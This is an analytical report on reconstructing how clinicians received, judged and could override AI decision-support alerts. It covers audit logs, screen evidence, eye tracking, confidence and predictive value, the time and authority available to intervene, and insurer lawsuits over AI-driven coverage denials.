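Few researchers check their logs this carefully. Rule and colleagues reviewed 85 studies that used audit logs to measure clinical activity and found that 19 (22%) had validated their measures. Only nine of the 85 (11%) had done so by direct observation, including the exercise with simulated patients. In studies that reported the size of the error, estimates of the time clinicians spent in the record per visit ranged from 33% too low to 43% too high, and estimates of appointment length ranged from 14% too low to 29% too high.

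A follow-up suggests that practice has not improved much. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) covered 102 more recent studies, of which eight reported any validation. It excluded studies of decision-support logs, so neither these figures nor the error rates above apply directly to AI alerts. The reasons for the errors probably apply to them too, because they come from how software treats the gaps between clicks.

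Epic, a large vendor of health record software, counts a clinician as active only while the gaps between clicks or keystrokes are shorter than five seconds. Cerner, a competitor, allows gaps of up to 45 seconds. A doctor who reads a warning for 15 seconds without touching the mouse would therefore count as active under Cerner's rule but not Epic's. According to several studies in the 2022 review, such measures undercount reading for this reason. Vendors also tend to summarise them by week or month for managers, so a reviewer interested in one afternoon should ask for the raw entries.

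Individual time stamps are more dependable than durations. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared logs with direct observation in 101 visits and found that physicians' log-in and log-off times agreed closely on average. But the differences in single visits varied far more than the averages did. This variation is tolerable in research on thousands of visits, but it matters if the case depends on whether a warning appeared just before or just after the doctor signed an order.

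### Printouts, screen recordings and stored screens

Reviewers often work from a printed record, which can differ a great deal from what the clinician saw. In *Caution* (2016), the defence lawyer Catherine Flynn describes an emergency patient who left hospital against medical advice after the doctor warned him he could end up paralysed. The doctor typed the warning into the electronic record, but the hospital's printout omitted it. A week later the patient was paralysed from the waist down, and he sued. When the doctor printed the record again, the warning appeared, which made it look as if he had added it after receiving the subpoena. The audit trail showed that he had entered it before a nurse recorded the patient's departure, but the case was dismissed only after the software vendor's representative testified about how the system worked.

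The printout was misleading because software builds a printed page from selected database fields at the moment of printing, rather than copying the screen. The page may leave out a pop-up, an icon or the red background that made a number stand out. It may also include text that was hidden in a closed panel while the clinician was working. A printout of AI output could therefore omit a warning that the clinician saw, or give prominence to one that was never displayed to her.

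Screen recording would remove most of this doubt. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an AI tool with clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, and used high-resolution recordings to capture exact timings and behaviour, such as how often they paged through a list. But only 12 participants, nine senior and three junior, had usable recordings, because the researchers needed both consent and complete data. The junior clinicians seemed to work faster with the tool, but with three people the result could easily have been chance (p = 0.130). Consent would probably be harder to get on a working ward, where recording would also capture other patients' data and every hesitation of the staff.

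Storing a rendering of the screen takes fewer resources. Each time the software displays a recommendation, it saves a still image, or else the layout version, window size and scroll position needed to redraw the screen. If an image takes 300 kilobytes and a hospital displays 5,000 recommendations a day, the images would fill about 550 gigabytes a year. That is comparable to the raw event logs of a single institution, which Rule and colleagues say can already reach hundreds of gigabytes a year. The image would establish the wording, the colours and whether the warning was in the visible part of the window, but not whether anyone looked at it.

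Clinicians may dislike having their screens stored. In interviews for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, they worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with the AI, especially if the hospital also archived its recommendations. The worry is understandable, since a stored screen makes it harder to deny having had a warning. But the fuller record cleared the doctor in the paralysis case, and a stored screen would also protect a clinician whose display had left out the warning.

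### What eye tracking can add

Routine records don't show where a clinician was looking. Researchers can measure this in simulations, and the results should make reviewers cautious about inferring attention from other evidence.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) studied 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After assessing the patient, the physician prescribed intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four different explanations, and the physician could confirm or change the prescription. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two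 of the six unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The physicians wore glasses with one camera facing outwards and two pointed at their eyes. Software counted their fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The physicians apparently noticed that something was wrong with the dose, but there is no good evidence that they turned to the explanations to find out what. They may have had little reason to, because the explanations for each patient were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe.

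The researchers also measured how far the advice moved each prescription:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

A physician who first prescribes 200 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 400 and settles on 250 has an influence score of 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. The number of fixations did not clearly correlate with this score, so a long look at a recommendation doesn't show whether it changed the decision.

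Physicians' own accounts did not match their gaze either, since the explanations they rated as useful were not the ones they had looked at most. A doctor who says months later that she studied the explanation on the screen may be sincere, but her statement is weak evidence that she did.

The experiment was small and its conditions were unusual. It displayed the advice on a 60-inch television, which few hospitals do, and physicians might have reacted less to borderline advice than they did to extreme doses. The researchers also had to exclude some physicians because the glasses couldn't track their pupils reliably. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a companion paper, reports that participants had to pass a calibration test and carry the laptop that recorded their gaze in a backpack. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a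 pilot with three radiologists and simulated AI marks on chest X-rays, the researchers discarded readings in which the tracker had captured the gaze for half the time or less. Since the method loses this much data in a laboratory, anyone reconstructing a real override is unlikely to have gaze data.

Eye tracking can still help indirectly. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that a user's decision to adopt AI advice does not show whether they went back to the original image to check it. The same is surely true of a decision to reject it. According to *Clinicians’ Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters*, gaze patterns can show which parts of a record clinicians read fully and which they overlook. A hospital could track other clinicians' gaze as they use a disputed screen. If most of them missed the warning, that would be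 evidence about the screen's design and would make one doctor's claim to have missed it more believable.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a doctor opens a patient summary at 14:02:10 and signs an order for a drug at 14:02:40. The page contains an AI warning about that drug, but she would have had to scroll down to see it. The audit log entry for the page doesn't establish that she saw the warning and overrode it, because the four states apply to the warning rather than to the page that contains it. If she didn't scroll down, the warning existed but never appeared on her screen.

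An investigator can check whether the warning was visible without scrolling by opening a simulated patient on the same model of computer, with the same software version and zoom level. If the warning is below the edge of the window and the system doesn't log scrolling, the investigator can conclude only that the clinician could have scrolled to it within the 30 seconds. A log entry for the server sending the warning to her computer wouldn't establish that it appeared on her screen, because the server sends the whole page, including the part below the edge.

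In the other case, a doctor leaves a chart open and walks away. Suppose an AI warning popped up on Jane Smith's screen at 13:08, during the eight-minute gap in the sample log. The software would log it as displayed even if Smith was down the corridor and couldn't see it. The log names the computer, so an entry under her account on a different machine at 13:09 would suggest that she had left. Location data would be stronger evidence. Adler-Milstein and colleagues describe studies at Mount Sinai Hospital and the Mayo Clinic in which emergency clinicians carried radio tags and researchers matched their movements to the audit log. Few reviewers will have such data, and a tag beside the workstation would not prove that its owner was facing the screen.

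Somebody may also have clicked "acknowledge" at 13:09. The click would be logged under Smith's name because the session was hers, even if a colleague had dismissed the pop-up to get to the chart.

Smith could also have been at the desk with a different patient's chart in front of her. Adler-Milstein and colleagues also describe a trial in which some clinicians could keep up to four records open at once. In the emergency department, those clinicians placed a third of their orders with all four open, which the researchers could find out only by creating a special log. With an ordinary log, a reviewer might know that Smith had opened the chart at 13:05 but not whether it was still on top at 13:08. The reviewer should then write that nobody can establish whether the warning reached her, rather than assume that it did because a careful doctor would have been watching.

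## What confidence the AI displayed

Once a reviewer knows that a warning reached the clinician, they need to find out how certain the warning looked. "The software was 90% sure" can refer to several different numbers, some of which have little to do with how likely the patient was to be ill.

### Kinds of confidence

Take an invented tool that warns of sepsis, and one patient on a ward.

| Kind of confidence | For this patient | Where it comes from |
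|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.81 | The model's calculation |
| Calibrated probability | 24% | A comparison of past scores with what happened to those patients |
| Alert threshold | 0.60 | A setting that the developer or hospital chooses |
| Label or colour | Red banner, "High risk" | The screen's designer |
| A language model's statement | "I am 90% confident" | Text that a chatbot generates if someone asks it about the patient |
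| The clinician's confidence | "Fairly sure it isn't sepsis" | The clinician |

A raw score may do no more than rank patients, but it looks like a probability because it usually lies between 0 and 1, and a careless designer could print 0.81 as "81%". To turn the score into a probability, the developer counts how often past patients with a given score had sepsis and fits a curve to the results. In this example, 24% of patients with scores near 0.81 had sepsis.

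A tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom it gives 24%, about 24% should turn out to have sepsis, and the same should hold at every other value:

P(sepsis | stated probability = *p*) = *p*

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites work from 2017 showing that modern neural networks are often wrong when their confidence is high and can be right when it is low.

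A calibrated tool can also lose its calibration when it moves to another hospital. Suppose that 20% of patients had sepsis where the developer built the tool, but only 5% do where the clinician works. A stated probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If septic patients look the same to the tool in both places, and so do the others, the correct odds at the new hospital are

4 × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 0.84

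which is a probability of about 46%. The screen would still show 80%.

The alert threshold discards most of the information in the risk score. A patient who scores 0.61 gets the same red banner as one who scores 0.98. Different vendors also don't have to use "high risk" for the same level of risk.

A language model's statement of certainty is weaker evidence still, because the model generates it as text, like the rest of its answer. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested ways of making such statements more accurate on multiple-choice questions about medical images. None of the methods made stated confidence better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning. This ability, called discrimination, is different from calibration. A model that gives 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly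 calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a clinician decide which answers to reject.

The clinician's confidence may differ from the software's, so it needs separate evidence. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They were somewhat more confident with the AI switched on, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), and their confidence was not related to whether the AI was right. Even truthful testimony from a doctor that she felt sure therefore doesn't show that the screen gave her grounds for it.

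### How often an alert is right

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right. It depends on the tool's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags), its specificity (the share of patients without the illness that it leaves unflagged) and the prevalence of the illness. Suppose the sepsis tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 2% of the hospital's patients have sepsis. Out of 10,000 patients:

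- 200 have sepsis, and the tool flags 180 of them.
- 9,800 do not have sepsis, and the tool flags 980 of them anyway.

Only 180 of the 1,160 alerts are right, or 15.5%. The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

which here gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098) = 0.155. In an intensive care unit where 20% of patients had sepsis, the same tool would be right in 69% of its alerts.

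The vendor can truthfully call this tool 90% accurate, because it classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 patients correctly. The label "high risk" is also defensible, since a flagged patient is nearly eight times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. But most flagged patients don't have sepsis, so a nurse who complains that the alert is usually wrong is also right.

A reviewer therefore needs both the display and the performance figures. A reviewer who has only the display will see that a doctor dismissed a "high risk" warning and may think her reckless, although more than five in six such warnings are false. But the reviewer may excuse her too easily if they have only the 15.5% figure. If the hospital had told her only that the tool was 90% accurate, she could not have worked out the 15.5%, and her reason for dismissing the alert must have been something else. A low figure also doesn't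 excuse dismissing every alert, which would miss 180 septic patients. Whether a 15.5% risk is high enough to call for treatment depends on the harms of treating and of waiting.

The figures should be local, because prevalence differs between hospitals and even between wards. They should also be figures the clinician received before the decision, perhaps in training slides, an email or a "model facts" label, which is a short summary of a model's performance for clinical users. If the hospital had measured the positive predictive value but recorded it only in a committee's minutes, that is evidence about the hospital's conduct, not about what the clinician knew.

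Local figures can be imprecise. If a hospital has had only 50 patients with scores near 0.81 and their true rate of sepsis is 24%, the observed rate could easily fall between 12% and 36%. Positive predictive value is also an average over all alerts. The invented patient's score was well above the threshold, so his risk was 24% rather than the average of 15.5%. A reviewer judging his case should use the calibrated probability if somebody stored it.

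A screen without a warning can also convey confidence. Interviewees for Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* feared that staff under pressure would start to treat a missing flag as a sign of low risk. With the invented tool, staff would usually be right to do so, since only 20 of the 8,840 unflagged patients have sepsis, but those 20 are a tenth of all the septic patients.

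### The fall in overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that a framework based on confidence and transparency reduced overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%. The override rate was 1.7% for diagnoses with 90–99% confidence, 48.1% for those with 80–89%, and 99.3% for those with 70–79%. The paper describes these results as clinicians' acceptance and rejection of AI advice.

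In fact, no clinician overrode anything. The researchers used 6,689 cardiovascular cases from MIMIC-III, an archive of patient records from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. A language model, Qwen 2.5, wrote a diagnosis for each case, and a formula then gave the diagnosis a score:

*S* = *w*₁ × confidence + *w*₂ × similarity + *w*₃ × length

Confidence is the level the language model itself stated, rescaled to run from 0.5 to 1. Similarity measures how closely the diagnosis matches the one the hospital had recorded for that patient. The length term favours diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. The model also rated how transparent its own reasoning was, and that rating determined the weights and a threshold. If *S* fell below the threshold, the study counted an override.

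Confidence affects the result by design. At moderate transparency, the formula weights confidence at 0.6, similarity at 0.3 and length at 0.1, and the threshold is 0.65. A diagnosis of suitable length with the maximum confidence score and the lowest similarity allowed, 0.1, scores 0.6 + 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.73, so it passes even though it barely resembles the patient's recorded diagnosis. With the minimum confidence score, a diagnosis of that length needs a similarity of at least 0.83. The fall from 87.64% came from repeated retuning of the settings, not from any change in how doctors behaved.

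The published count of overrides in the top confidence band is also wrong. The text gives 390 overrides among 2,298 diagnoses, which would be 17%. Subtracting the overrides in the other two bands from the total leaves 40, which matches the reported 1.7%.

The design can show how a proposed rule would sort old cases, but not how clinicians react to a confidence figure, because none of them saw one and a real clinician would not have the discharge diagnosis to compare with the AI's. A high acceptance rate also doesn't show that the model was calibrated. Yu and colleagues say they plan to compare the formula with physicians' real overrides. Until they do, an expert witness should not cite the 1.7% as evidence that doctors rarely reject a high-confidence diagnosis.

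### How clinicians respond when the AI is wrong

Several recent experiments have had clinicians make the decisions. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 American professionals, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images with a tool that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores raised their trust but led them to rely on the tool too much, which lowered their accuracy. When the scores were low, they agreed with the tool less and took longer. These results support a clinician's claim that a high score swayed her, but the experiment was small and everyone went through its stages in the same order, so practice and fatigue could have affected the comparisons. The tool may also have given its lowest scores to the hardest images, which would take longer to classify anyway.

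A larger study shows why reviewers should trace news reports to the original paper. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) summarised a *Nature Medicine* article about AI help with diagnosing skin conditions. It reported that primary care physicians improved by 17.7% when a language model explained the prediction and by 25.8% with the basic prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), shows that the "basic" version also displayed the model's confidence, which a reader of the summary could miss. No group saw a prediction with neither a confidence figure nor an explanation, so the study can't show what effect displaying confidence has.

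The summary also describes some explanations as intentionally low-quality. In the preprint, the language model produced each explanation in a single pass, and dermatologists rated the quality afterwards.

Xu and colleagues found that wrong predictions had almost no effect on the 153 physicians' accuracy but markedly reduced that of lay people. The physicians' result offers limited reassurance, because without help they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so most had no correct answer to lose. The order in which the physician and the AI answer may matter too. Among physicians who saw the language model's explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if the AI's answer came before their own. But each of the eight groups had only about 19 physicians, so this is a difference of roughly four people.

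Citations can make an AI answer look certain even when no confidence score is displayed. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer written questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 of these cases (92%) when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did.

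The numbers are small. The physicians also supplied the ratings themselves, so someone who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the source. Still, the gap is wide enough that a reviewer should read the stored passages and judge whether they seemed to support the answer.

Clinicians were much harder to sway in other experiments. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* kept a correct answer despite wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%), and changed a wrong answer after correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an oesophageal condition, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases.

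The experiments conflict, so a lawyer could find one to support either side. Experience explains some of the variation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 breast-imaging residents, the odds of following a wrong estimate were about a tenth as high for advanced residents as for those early in training. Results like these can make a clinician's account more or less plausible, but they can't establish what influenced a particular doctor in a particular case.

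### The same score as a percentage and as a red banner

Suppose two hospitals use the invented sepsis tool, and each has a patient with a raw score of 0.81. The first hospital's screen shows "24% risk of sepsis", while the second's shows a red banner with the words "High risk of sepsis". Both doctors hold off on antibiotics and order another blood test in two hours, and both patients turn out to have sepsis.

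The software had calculated the same risk for both patients, but the people who designed the screens presented it differently. The second doctor looks worse because she seems to have defied a stronger warning. The first doctor knew that about three in four such patients don't have sepsis. She also saw the 24% figure, so a reviewer can fairly ask why she thought that risk could wait two hours. The second doctor could not have known the figure from the banner.

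There is little direct evidence on how much the format would have affected the clinician. The closest comparison is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI help. Those who saw the AI's probabilities followed its correct answers less often than those who saw only its prediction (55.0% against 62.5%), but recovered from its wrong answers more often (35.0% against 27.5%). Overall accuracy was about the same. The experiment did not test colours, and answering admission test questions is very different from treating a septic patient.

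A percentage on the screen may be a raw score rather than a probability, so it is not always more informative than a banner. If the first hospital's software had printed its raw score as "81%", the first doctor would have been the one who appeared to reject a near-certain diagnosis. The reviewer needs the tool's documentation to find out which kind of number the screen showed.

For the second doctor, the main question is what the hospital had told her about the banner. If her training had included the local positive predictive value of 15.5%, she knew that most banners were false alarms, but not that this patient's risk was higher than average for a flagged patient. If she had received no figures, she had only her own experience to go on, which can mislead. At 15.5%, the chance that ten alerts in a row are all false is 0.845¹⁰, or nearly one in five, and a doctor who had seen such a run might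 well conclude that the banner was worthless. If the alert log shows such a run, that plausibly explains why she discounted the warning, and the reviewer should also ask why the hospital never told her that about one banner in six is correct.

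## Whether the clinician was able to intervene

A clinician can receive a clear warning with an accurate probability and still have no practical way to act on her own judgment. If a reviewer doesn't check for this, an outcome that the software, the staffing or a hospital rule had already determined will look like the clinician's free choice.

A clinician was able to intervene only if she simultaneously knew of the recommendation and had enough time, the authority to depart from it, a working control in the system and an alternative to offer the patient.

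| Condition | Main evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Display records, audit log, testimony | Opening a page doesn't prove that she read the warning on it |
| Time | Time stamps from the AI tool and from the device that acted; staffing rota | Two systems' clocks can differ by more than the margin in dispute |
| Authority | Written policy, training material, disciplinary records | Ward practice may be stricter or looser than the policy |
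| Working control | A test on the same software version; error logs | A button may work for the tester but not for a user with her permissions |
| Alternative | Pharmacy stock, on-call list, bed records | A drug in stock may still have been an hour away |

To count as knowing of a recommendation, a clinician must also know what will happen if nobody responds. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes systems that can adjust a patient's oxygen flow with little human input. A nurse who reads "recommended flow: 4 litres" on such a system may take it for advice when the machine is about to make the change itself. The wording of the message and her training records are the best evidence of whether she could have known that it would.

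To test whether the override control works, an investigator can repeat the override on a simulated patient, using an account with the clinician's permissions. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight is not evidence that the control worked on the day in question.

### Enough time

The time condition is an inequality:

*t*(notice) + *t*(check) + *t*(act) < *T*

Here *T* is the time between the message appearing and the action taking effect.

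Suppose an AI tool controls an infusion of a drug that raises blood pressure. It displays a message that it will increase the rate in 120 seconds unless somebody rejects the change. The nurse is at the next bed and notices the message after 70 seconds. She needs 40 seconds to check the patient and find that a slipped sensor has produced a false low reading, and another 20 seconds to log in and reject the change.

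70 + 40 + 20 = 130 seconds

The clinician is ten seconds too late to intervene. A reviewer who counted only the time for checking and clicking would get 60 seconds and might conclude that she had twice the time she needed.

She could, however, have rejected the change without checking it, because 70 + 20 is only 90 seconds, but she did not have time for an informed override. Whether she should have rejected it unchecked depends on which mistake is worse for the patient. Because the patient's blood pressure really was falling, blocking the drug could have been the more dangerous one. If the screen had offered a pause button that took five seconds to press, she could have held the change at 75 seconds and then checked the patient, so a missing pause button is evidence about the design of the tool.

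A clinician who misses the deadline may still be able to intervene usefully. The nurse could have lowered the rate at 130 seconds, and the extra ten seconds of a slightly faster infusion would harm few patients. The inequality doesn't excuse her if she left it running for another 20 minutes. A single large injection, however, might be impossible to reverse after the deadline.

Even if nurses notice such messages after 50 seconds on average, for a total of 110, many could take 60 seconds or more and miss the deadline. Real response times can be much longer. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-bed ward in Shenzhen where the median time to respond to an alert fell from 8.4 minutes to 2.1 after the hospital installed AI monitoring. This is a large improvement, reported by the hospital's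 own staff, but with a median of 2.1 minutes (126 seconds), a change on a two-minute timer would have run before staff responded to at least half of those alerts.

The logs show how long this nurse took, but the reviewer also has to judge how long a competent nurse would have taken in her place. A 70-second delay spent handling another alert is different from one spent on a private phone call. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that staff there must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, and he estimates about half are false. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests and monitors its tools and that care teams still make the decisions.

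### Authority on paper and on the ward

The Shenzhen hospital's written policy allows licensed physicians to override any AI recommendation. Nurses may reject task suggestions, such as a reminder to measure vital signs, but they must consult a physician before overriding a recommendation about diagnosis or treatment. The system logs every override automatically.

A written rule helps a reviewer, but this one leaves unclear whether the physician has to agree to the override or only be told about it. It may also be hard to tell a task from a treatment, since taking blood from a patient with suspected sepsis is both a nursing task and an early step in treatment. The log will contain the nurse's override but perhaps not the phone call before it, so an override that followed the policy could look like a breach.

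A duty to consult adds another term to the inequality, the time the consultation takes. If the nurse with the infusion had noticed the message after 30 seconds, she would have needed 90 seconds in total and met the deadline. A one-minute call to a doctor would have raised that to 150 seconds, and she would have missed it. Even if the hospital allowed nurses to challenge any treatment recommendation after calling a doctor, she could not have challenged this one in time.

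In the United States, nurses and hospitals sometimes disagree about whether nurses may override an alert. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that a patient had sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, she was sure the software had failed to account for the patient's leukaemia. She said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, and the test was negative. UC Davis replied that the protocol was recommended but not compulsory, and that it did not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly departed from standards of care. It said a nurse who strongly disagreed with an alert should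 use her clinical judgment and contact the physician.

Both accounts may be sincere, because a hospital can intend a protocol as advice while its charge nurses enforce it as an order. A reviewer would want the text of the protocol, the training slides and the records of what happened to nurses who skipped the blood test. If no nurse ever skipped it, the absence of disciplinary cases would be weak evidence that nurses were free to skip it.

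Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, refused to give intravenous fluids to an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. A sepsis flag had appeared for her, and the charge nurse told him to start the fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs, but the charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway. A physician overheard the argument and ordered a different treatment. Until then, Hart could decline to give the fluids but couldn't prescribe anything else, though the woman plainly needed treatment. The hospital would not comment on the case and said that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not supersede it.

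The published accounts differ on what the physician ordered. In Scientific American's version, the physician ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure, instead of fluids. In Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. The medication orders in the chart would settle the point, so an investigator should read them before relying on anyone's memory.

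Surveys suggest that these nurses are not unusual, though the figures are rough. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of that group, 17% said they were allowed to override the software, 31% said they were not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The group has only about 250 people, the question covered staffing as well as care, and the union campaigns on the issue. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports an August 2026 commercial survey of 202 nurses, in which only 38% felt safe overriding AI and 57% had to write extra documentation explaining exceptions.

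American legislators have tried to give clinicians a legal right to override AI. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would require employers to let clinicians override AI "in a timely manner". It would also forbid employers to punish an appropriate override, whether by dismissal, a poor appraisal or a more burdensome schedule. Its sponsors introduced the bill in October 2025, and it went to committee. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), California enacted AB 1979 in September 2026. From January 2027, the law will require health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed clinician exercises independent judgment when AI informs care. But Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have banned retaliation against staff for relying on such AI or declining to. He objected that the labour commissioner, who would have handled complaints,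 lacks the expertise to judge clinical standards.

### Pressure to follow the software

Clinicians may have the authority to disagree with the software but still expect their employer to penalise them for it. The most detailed allegations of this kind concern American health insurers, whose clinicians decide what the insurer will pay for rather than how to treat the patient. The Senate bill would protect these clinicians too.

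nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* recounts the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff in a class action. As DLA Piper (2025) summarise the complaint, it alleges that the insurer used nH Predict in place of physicians and regardless of what the treating doctor recommended.

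The most direct allegation of pressure concerns naviHealth's staff. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. How much discretion this left them depends on whether the target applied to each patient or to an employee's total, which the newsletter does not specify. If it applied to each patient, a prediction of 20 days would allow a deviation of about five hours, which is effectively no discretion. If it applied to an employee's total over 100 such patients, the margin would be 20 days, enough to give two patients ten extra days each.

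UnitedHealthcare calls the lawsuit's claims "unfounded allegations" and insists that medical directors make the decisions (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

No court has yet decided which side is right. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed part of the case but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith continue. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would give them a remedy. About three weeks later Pappas (2025), a lawyer for the insurer, asked for leave to seek reconsideration or clarification. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge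 ordered the insurer to hand over a wide range of documents about its AI-driven claims processes, including material on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors. The best evidence about pressure would be the target itself and the files of any employees who missed it.

The "90% error rate" that news reports often give for nH Predict is also an allegation. It is the share of appealed denials that the insurer reversed, and the complaint says only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

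The dispute about Cigna, another insurer, is over how long its doctors spent on each denial. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in 2023 that internal documents showed Cigna's doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months. That is about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. A lawsuit similarly alleges that a system called PxDx let the doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that plan members asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of three million people.

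If the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors can't have read the patients' files. But it measures the time they spent, and the inequality depends on the time they had available. A doctor might sign a batch in a minute because she trusts the software, in which case she could have opened a file, or because her employer expects thousands of decisions a month, in which case she may have had no real opportunity to. Only quotas, workload figures and testimony can distinguish these two explanations.

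### Who absorbs the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when such a system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the companies behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator.

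Lawton and colleagues warn of a similar idea, the "liability sink", named after the heat sink that draws heat away from a machine component. They fear that AI companies will respond to doubts about their products by adding a clinician to give formal final approval to every decision. If one of the five conditions usually fails, her approval changes very little for patients, but it gives a claimant somebody to sue. The nurse with the infusion had the formal power to reject every change, but she had ten seconds less than she needed.

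In Lawton and colleagues' study, clinicians and the actors who played patients agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This is evidence of what people expect, not of what courts do. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports Medical Protection's view that a doctor who rejects sound AI advice may face an allegation of negligence, while one who follows bad advice becomes the obvious target for damages. Medical Protection defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in the matter, and its research foundation funded Lawton and colleagues' work.

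The Shenzhen policy comes close to making this bind explicit. A clinician who overrides a correct recommendation is liable for the resulting harm. Treating clinicians also keep ultimate responsibility for the final decision, which seems to include responsibility for following an incorrect recommendation. The developer is liable if the harm resulted directly from a proven design flaw, insufficient training data or a known error that it failed to fix. Often nobody can tell whether a recommendation was correct until the patient has recovered or deteriorated.

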